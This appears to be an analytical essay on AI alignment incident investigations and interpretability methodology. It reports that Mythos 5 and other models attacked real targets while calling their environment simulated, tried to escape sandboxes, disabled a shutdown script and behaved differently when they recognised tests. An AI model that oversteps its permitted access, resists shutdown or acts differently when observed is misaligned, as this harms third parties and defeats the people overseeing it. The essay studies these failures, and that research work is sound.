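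This comparison does not rule out the innocent reading, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing for an NLA to describe. The comparison may also have been very small, since only 15 other answers to the same question said the model would not act against a real target. If it used only those, there would be about a 48 per cent chance of seeing no signal even if the signal were equally common in both groups. A stricter control would use answers in which a model correctly argues that a simulated environment is simulated. If the NLA's descriptions mentioned rationalisation there too, the signal would not indicate whether a model was being honest.

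Anthropic considers the readings weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state, and inconclusive on their own. The readings are hard to rely on, especially since similar ones did not help AI agents explain natural behaviour in CHIVE.

### What Mythos 5 could recognise

The behavioural evidence is stronger. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier transcript. The copies classified 79 per cent of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three outputs (about 1 per cent) as evidence of the real internet. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

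Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but bias may not explain the whole gap. The copies were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the model during the incident. They also lacked the original prompt, which said there was no internet access. A careful person who had read that prompt would also discount some signs that the situation was real.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the prompt explains the whole gap. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 per cent, and later it was close to zero, although the signs of a real system had accumulated and the original instructions had not changed. The figure rose to about 40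 per cent after the second compaction, when a summary replaced the model's long working history. This suggests that the history itself had influenced the answers.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent, when the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, the model withdrew its earlier admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7 per cent. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a stable belief, but the researchers can't tell which ones from the answers alone.

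### What changed its actions

The July explanation implied that Mythos 5 acted because it took its surroundings to be simulated. If so, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript and letting the model continue. When signs of a real system appeared just before the model committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent. But the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Edits at an earlier point also made no clear difference to its actions.

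This is better evidence against the July explanation than the activation readings, because the researchers changed the stated belief and measured what happened. But it doesn't show that the model ignored whether the host was real. When an edited output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

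The timing of a reminder also mattered. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when this was the latest message, in 55 per cent when it had taken one turn since, and in 40 per cent when it had taken three. It never stopped without the reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues a course of action partly because it has already been following it.

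The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same momentum effect, but different evidence changed each model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 openly described its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model engaged with the target (69 per cent before and 67 per cent after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was limited to reading information. The internal research model, by contrast, always backed off when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never did when they began it with a statement that the target was simulated.

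An explanation based on any one of these incidents would have been partly wrong about the other two. The terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" are broad enough to cover all three, but they describe behavior that several mechanisms could produce.

The replays are also limited evidence about ordinary behaviour. They start after the model has spent a long time on the task, sometimes after it has done harm, and another Claude model simulates the results of its later actions. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the results, and is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute rates. The experiments are better evidence of what sustained the conduct once it was under way than of how often a model would get into that position.

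### From the incidents to ordinary use

Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. To test whether it extended beyond the original runs, the company built simulated security exercises that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor ran the exercises and adapted them as it went. Other scenarios involved ordinary software engineering, data work and system administration tasks that the model could finish only by testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it works).

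| Model | Severely harmful act in a security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in a coding scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column shows that the Mythos 5 incident was not a one-off, at least under similar conditions. The second shows that models can push past boundaries without being asked for a cyberattack, which weakens the company's reason for thinking such conduct unlikely in ordinary use. However, trying to leave a sandbox is less serious, and these tasks were also impossible by permitted means. Mythos 5 was not unusual in making such attempts either. Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to make them, but in the company's own chart the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate, at 70 per cent.

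To estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, we would need

rate in use = share of sessions with the triggering conditions × chance of misconduct under those conditions

The simulations estimate only the second term, and probably overestimate it, because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct. Anthropic says it does not know how often conditions such as an impossible task or unclear permission arise in deployment. If they arose together in one session in 100,000, a model with an 82 per cent chance of misconduct in such sessions would misbehave in about eight sessions per million. If they arose together in one in 1,000, it would misbehave in about 820 per million. That uncertainty is far larger than the 2.5-fold difference between the rates of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the security exercise.

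Training records give some evidence from episodes that nobody designed to provoke misconduct. A classifier found mild biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, in about 2 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes late in training. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, which was true in training. These findings support the activity claim for the mild forms, although training episodes are not a representative sample of use. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild forms relate to the severe form in the incident.

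Anthropic's comparison between models is another reason for caution. In 12 scenarios designed to elicit biased reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 was among the worst performers and Mythos 5 did somewhat better. Yet Opus 4.6 committed severely harmful acts in only 21 per cent of the security exercises, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate. A tendency towards biased reasoning can't by itself explain why Mythos 5's rate was so high, although older models may have lacked the skill or persistence to do as much harm.

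Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not reproduce the conditions behind the incidents. It is adding tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents, but considers reliably detecting every failure before deployment an unsolved problem. The incidents involved models trained months apart in different ways, which made it hard to draw broad conclusions. The company's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

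### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge, and in the worst case tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately left internet access open. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

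Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate, with nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) affected. The nine were not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such conduct was in other contexts.

A replay can make the conduct look much more common than it is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The 83 per cent applies only to runs that reach that point, and most runs never did. The other models were also continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun, so their rates may be different in runs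 they start themselves.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the Institute ran their own replays, editing the summary of earlier work that the model receives after a compaction. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the task. When allowed to continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

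This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the model's stated view of the situation could change while its actions stayed the same. The Institute's edits had less effect than the single line that stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, perhaps because that line was in the latest output and the edits were in a summary of past work. Anthropic's scope reminders also became less effective within a few turns.

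In the Institute's replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between answers and actions in just three models, all Anthropic's. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and found similar attacks by other models. The behavior is therefore not limited to one transcript or one developer, although all the scenarios were security challenges.

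By October, Anthropic seems to have come to see the problem as broader. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes the company as saying the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". This is compatible with its September view if the tendency is general but rarely leads to serious harm in ordinary use, where neither investigation measured it.

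### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

Later Claude models generally did better than Mythos 5 in these simulations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Some direct evidence suggests that training helps. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more exercises that rewarded it for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a task could not be done. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. But the exercises might also have taught the model to recognise tests of its conduct, which would have improved its scores too, because they came from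 simulated tests.

The Institute's doubts concern a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in its replays. After reading the transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues thought part of the improvement might come from the model reasoning more often that someone could be testing its alignment. Such reasoning generally led models not to attack. They did not rule out a real improvement as well, so the disagreement may mostly be about how much each explanation contributes.

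Recognising a test can also make a model's conduct worse. In Anthropic's security exercises, every run with a severely harmful act included a statement that the environment, or at least the people in it, were not real. Concluding that nothing is real may make a model more likely to do harm, while concluding that its behaviour is being checked may make it less likely to. OpenAI's finding that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests fits the first pattern. Researchers therefore can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every rate in the same direction, and have to find out how the model interpreted the test.

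A model in a simulation is correct when it concludes that nothing is real. Anthropic therefore can't tell how much of the remaining misconduct by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 comes from biased reasoning and how much comes from correctly inferring that an unconvincing test isn't real. These two models concluded that they were in a simulation less often than Mythos 5 did, and they were less likely to cause severe harm even when they reached that conclusion. This is encouraging, but it doesn't address the Institute's concern, because a model can believe its surroundings are real and still suspect that someone is assessing its conduct.

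Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while acting on the real internet. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a model that holds back when it recognises an alignment test may act differently when it doesn't notice one. The Institute's researchers left GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust any conclusion.

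## What a claim about ordinary behaviour has to show

Neither Anthropic nor the UK AI Security Institute measured how often the behaviour they investigated occurs in ordinary use. Researchers have proposed general standards for interpretability findings, mostly in position papers. Nine of these standards matter for a claim that extends from failures to ordinary behaviour. The table gives the error each one guards against, with an example.

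| Standard | Error it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data for finding and testing | An explanation that fits only the cases that suggested it | Directions for recalling a fact, fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair |
| Matched controls | Mistaking something that accompanies failures for their cause | The "cryptographic keys" feature, which responded to the word "keys" |
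| A representative sample of ordinary inputs | Misjudging how often a mechanism is active | Signs of test awareness on 26 per cent of programming problems but in under 1 per cent of real conversations |
| Interventions within the normal range | Effects that never occur in the unaltered model | A patch that activated a dormant pathway in GPT-2 |
| Comparison with random networks | Findings that the method produces on any network | Probes for film reviews that did no better on BERT than on randomised copies |
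| Comparison with reading the transcript | Crediting a tool with what the text already shows | AI agents that explained Gemma's odd behaviour no better with tools than without |
| A prediction stated in advance | Choosing the favourable result afterwards | Deception probes that scored 0.797 with prompts picked afterwards and 0.721 with one picked beforehand |
| A measured share of behaviour | Taking a minor mechanism for the main one | A shortcut in small bracket models that had no detectable effect on familiar strings |
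| A stated scope | Extending a finding to untested inputs or models | A Mary-and-John circuit that did worse when letters replaced the names |

### Choosing the inputs

An explanation can look right simply because researchers tested it on the data that suggested it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work on BERT in which single neurons seemed to represent simple concepts, partly because the datasets covered a narrow range of text. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing on other kinds of text, using random or complete samples instead of hand-picked examples, and reporting the cases that don't fit. Researchers studying failures should at least set some aside before looking for a mechanism.

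New data from the same source may not show which of two properties a neuron represents if the two always occur together in that source. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. One neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine form. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might represent either property. If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which is a bias. If it represents "man", the model is only expressing what it takes the person's gender to be. More sentences about male doctors would not settle the question, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse would. In a study of failures, a matched control separates the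 suspected cause from the error by keeping one and removing the other.

Controls still don't show what happens in ordinary use. Vilas and colleagues want explanations to hold under naturalistic conditions, since users word their questions in more varied ways than experimenters do. They also say a good explanation should distinguish between a model failing to recall a fact because it never learned it and failing because of how the prompt was worded. The format of the text can matter too. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature identified on chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

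### Interventions and baselines

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels, using refusals as its example. At the first level, a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, which shows that information about refusal can be read from that layer. At the second, changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that those activations affect refusals on the prompts tested, but other parts of the model may also produce refusals, and the effect may disappear on new jailbreaks. The third and highest level establishes whether, in a single run, the model would have refused that particular prompt if a certain activation had been different.

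Joshi and colleagues think that claims at the highest level are mostly impossible to verify at present. This seems too pessimistic for language models, because a researcher can rerun a prompt with the same random seed and one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. It is still hard to decide what the rest of the model should do during the rerun, because later layers may compensate for the change.

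Lan and colleagues warn against using altered prompts that push activations outside their normal range. They add that measuring the output differently can change which components look most important. They suggest using several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary.

Running a method on random networks or shuffled labels checks the method itself. Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosophy of science. A test is severe if it would probably reveal that the proposed mechanism was absent, if that were the case. A method that finds a plausible feature in every random network fails this standard, however convincing the feature looks in the real one.

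A transcript is a different kind of baseline because it may already contain the explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind advise researchers to start by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, and to use more complicated methods only when these fail. Trying the simple methods first also shows how much a complicated one adds.

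### Predictions, shares and scope

Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and judge that none clearly meets all three criteria. The ratings are their own judgements rather than experimental results, but the criteria are sensible. A prediction is most useful when researchers write it down before they see the data.

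Biderman and colleagues describe a case in which researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. In their first experiments, the order of the text made no difference, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. Biderman and colleagues present this as good scientific practice, and it probably is, but it also shows a weakness of stating predictions in advance. Researchers can rescue almost any hypothesis by blaming the method, so they should also say beforehand which result would make them give it up.

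For the share of behaviour that an explanation covers, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general measure. In simplified notation, the error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, answer that follows from e)

A question might be what the model would output if a researcher changed a certain activation, and D measures how wrong the answer predicted from the explanation is. If D is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, an explanation that yields correct answers to 80 of 100 questions has an average error of 0.2. Researchers should report this figure, because even the best explanation of its kind can leave a lot unexplained.

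When several explanations perfectly fit the answers to a set of questions, dropping some of the questions never reduces the number that fit and may increase it. By the same reasoning, a study that covers only failures leaves at least as many rival explanations as one that also covers ordinary runs. Rival explanations are a problem in practice. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour, until a third found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.

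Finally, researchers have to say where the claim applies. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a finding about one model should hold for another, and distinguishes five ways two mechanisms can correspond: what they do, where they are, when they develop in training, how they connect to other components, and how they are arranged in the model's weights or activations. Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random starting points.

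Such heads tended to appear at a very consistent point in training, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. But they appeared in different layers, even in models of the same size. "Pythia models develop these heads early in training" is therefore a better claim than "the head is in layer 3". Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns alone and did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions, so the results don't show that the heads do the same job in every model.

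### An invented example

In an invented case, an assistant gives 50 wrong answers to factual questions, and its developer's researchers want to know why. They set 25 of the answers aside and compare the other 25 with 25 randomly chosen correct answers. One sparse-autoencoder feature is active in 23 of the 25 wrong answers and 3 of the 25 correct ones. When they repeat the search on 20 copies of the model with random weights, no copy has a feature that separates the two groups as well as this one does.

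They could easily name this an error feature. But in nearly all of the 23 cases, the user had proposed an answer, as in "The bridge opened in 1912, didn't it?" The researchers therefore suspect that the feature represents the user's proposal and that the model leans towards it. If so, the feature should also be at work in correct answers, because users often propose the right one. Before looking at more data, they write down what they expect in ordinary conversations:

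- The feature will be active in at least 80 per cent of conversations where the user proposes an answer, and in under 5 per cent of the rest.
- Where it is active, replacing its value will change at least 20 per cent of the answers.

The matched controls are 50 conversations in which the user proposed a wrong answer to a similar question and the assistant corrected it. The ordinary sample is 3,000 conversations drawn at random from all those in which users asked factual questions in one month.

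The researchers replace the feature's value with the one it had on a similar question where the user proposed nothing, so the new value is a normal one. They then rerun the prompt with the same random seed. Since any interference may change a few answers, they also replace the value of a randomly chosen feature of similar strength and subtract the changes this causes.

| Conversations | Feature active | Answers changed, after subtraction |
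|---|---|---|
| 25 wrong answers set aside | 22 (88%) | 15 (60%) |
| 50 matched controls | 45 (90%) | 2 (4%) |
| 3,000 ordinary conversations | 297 (9.9%) | 27 (0.9%) |

The feature is as common in the matched controls as in the failures, so it doesn't represent error. In the ordinary sample, users proposed an answer in 300 conversations. The feature was active in 270 of those (90 per cent) and in 27 of the other 2,700 (1 per cent). The researchers expected this, but their prediction about the effect of replacing the feature was wrong. Replacing it changed 33 answers, while replacing the random feature changed 6. The difference of 27 is about 9 per cent of the conversations where the feature was active.

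The existence claim holds, because replacing the feature changed most of the wrong answers that the researchers had set aside. The activity claim also holds, because the feature is active in about 10 per cent of ordinary conversations. The share claim fails if it means that the assistant usually answers questions this way. The feature determined about 0.9 per cent of ordinary answers (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 1.3 per cent), compared with 60 per cent of the wrong ones. That 0.9 per cent might still matter to a company worried about users talking its assistant into mistakes.

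The small effect could mean that something else compensates when the feature changes. To check, the researchers delete the user's proposal from the prompt. This changes 54 more answers than equally small but irrelevant edits do. The feature therefore seems to account for about half of a proposal's influence, and the rest must reach the answer by other routes.

Anyone reading the 50 transcripts might have guessed that the users' proposals caused the failures. The work on activations identified one way the proposals influence the answer, and the ordinary sample showed that this influence rarely decides it. These findings apply to one version of the assistant and to the kind of factual questions users asked that month. They would need to be checked again after retraining, or for long tasks in which the model acts on its own.

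### When a mechanism never appears in the sample

Suppose that the feature had instead been inactive in all 3,000 ordinary conversations. The researchers couldn't conclude that it is never active, but they could put a limit on how often it is. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no cases in n conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. If the rate were above 1 in 1,000, there would be no cases in the sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so the researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For other large samples, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of runs, so a limit of one in a million would require about 3 million runs. Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows up to 1,000 cases a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

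The rule works only if every ordinary conversation had the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose the researchers looked only at English conversations, and the feature is active in 5 per cent of conversations in other languages, which make up a fifth of all use. The true rate is then 1 per cent, ten times the supposed limit. Increasing the sample to 3 million English conversations would lower the calculated limit to one in a million and make the wrong answer look more certain. A sample of test prompts has the same problem if models behave differently in tests.

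The runs also have to be independent. If the 3,000 runs are 3,000 messages from 100 conversations, and the feature is either active throughout a conversation or not at all, the researchers have only 100 independent observations and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. Even with 3,000 independent runs, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000 if the method misses the feature in half the cases where it is active.

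The same arithmetic applies to samples of models. If a mechanism appeared in all nine training runs of a Pythia model, then at the same confidence level up to 28 per cent of such runs could still lack it. Extending the claim to language models in general would be harder because, as Trott points out, companies and researchers release models for their own purposes, so the available models are not a representative sample.

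### Does a useful explanation have to describe normal operation?

Few failure studies meet all nine standards, and some researchers doubt that they need to. Nanda and colleagues judge interpretability work by its success on proxy tasks, which are testable tasks that stand in for a longer-term goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) defends this approach by arguing that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective test and that an insight can be true without being useful.

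For example, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied. This was enough to answer their question, which was whether the conduct had a benign explanation, and they did not go on to study the model's activations or its behaviour in normal use.

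The answer still covered only the model they had tested. Nanda and colleagues mention that Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. A fix that works for one model is little evidence about others, and confusion may explain one model's failure without explaining another's.

Another example from Nanda and colleagues comes closer to a claim about ordinary behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about real use, then subtracted that difference from its activations while it worked. The rate of misconduct rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a success for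 partial understanding, since it didn't require a full account of how the model recognises tests.

That is reasonable if the aim was to show that a score of zero could not be trusted. But as a measure of how the model behaves when it isn't being tested, the 8 per cent is reliable only if the subtraction removed test awareness and nothing else. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also contain concepts related to misconduct, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour, though they doubt that this happened. Ruling it out would require evidence that meets the stricter standards, such as a check of what the same subtraction does in ordinary conversations.

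Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other explanations under which a method would succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. Their objection is strong when nobody can measure the real goal, as with deception in future models, but weaker when somebody can. For example, Google's engineers could improve their probes for cyberattack requests by measuring the errors directly, without knowing which mechanism the probes detected.

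Nanda and colleagues also found the weakness of those sparse-autoencoder probes by testing them on a task. They had expected an interpretable classifier to handle unfamiliar data better, but it mostly did not. They advise researchers to ask whether a result holds on a different distribution. On this point, the two sides disagree less than their position papers suggest.

Biderman and colleagues set a stricter test for claims about mechanisms. An explanation that identifies a real mechanism should predict the model's behaviour when researchers change the inputs in controlled ways that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts. This test would have exposed many of the false findings in the table, but passing it doesn't prove that the explanation is right. In the small bracket models, the attention heads that predicted a model's rule apparently did not implement it.

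A mechanism can also fail the test and still explain ordinary behaviour. A correct description of how the bracket models handled familiar strings would have led to wrong predictions about the few models that fell back on a shortcut when given new strings. Biderman and colleagues allow for this by requiring that the change preserve the mechanism, but researchers then have to check separately that the mechanism is still operating. For a claim about ordinary behaviour, researchers must test the change from the failures to a representative sample of ordinary inputs. More unusual inputs help them find where the claim stops applying.

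Defenders of more ambitious research want more than either standard requires. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues for fully understanding how networks work, partly because this would make it much easier to work out what is happening when something looks wrong. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that research has so far explained mostly the clear part. If they are right, even a correctly described mechanism will often explain well under 100 per cent of the behaviour in question.

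The pragmatic standard seems right for deciding whether a tool is worth using or whether a fix works. It can also cover ordinary behaviour, because Nanda and colleagues accept a falsifiable prediction about the effect of an intervention as a proxy task. The researchers in the invented example could have used their prediction about 3,000 conversations as such a task. But the standard doesn't justify a claim about how a model normally works when the only evidence is success with the model's failures. Exploratory studies are different because their purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts them from its requirements.

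Much of the trouble comes from how results are worded. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. They did not show that these claims were wrong, and they attribute the gap more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. In a typical case, a patching experiment shows an effect on the tested prompts, and the paper describes this as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. Readers can reasonably take that to mean the model always produces the behaviour that way, which the experiment did not test.
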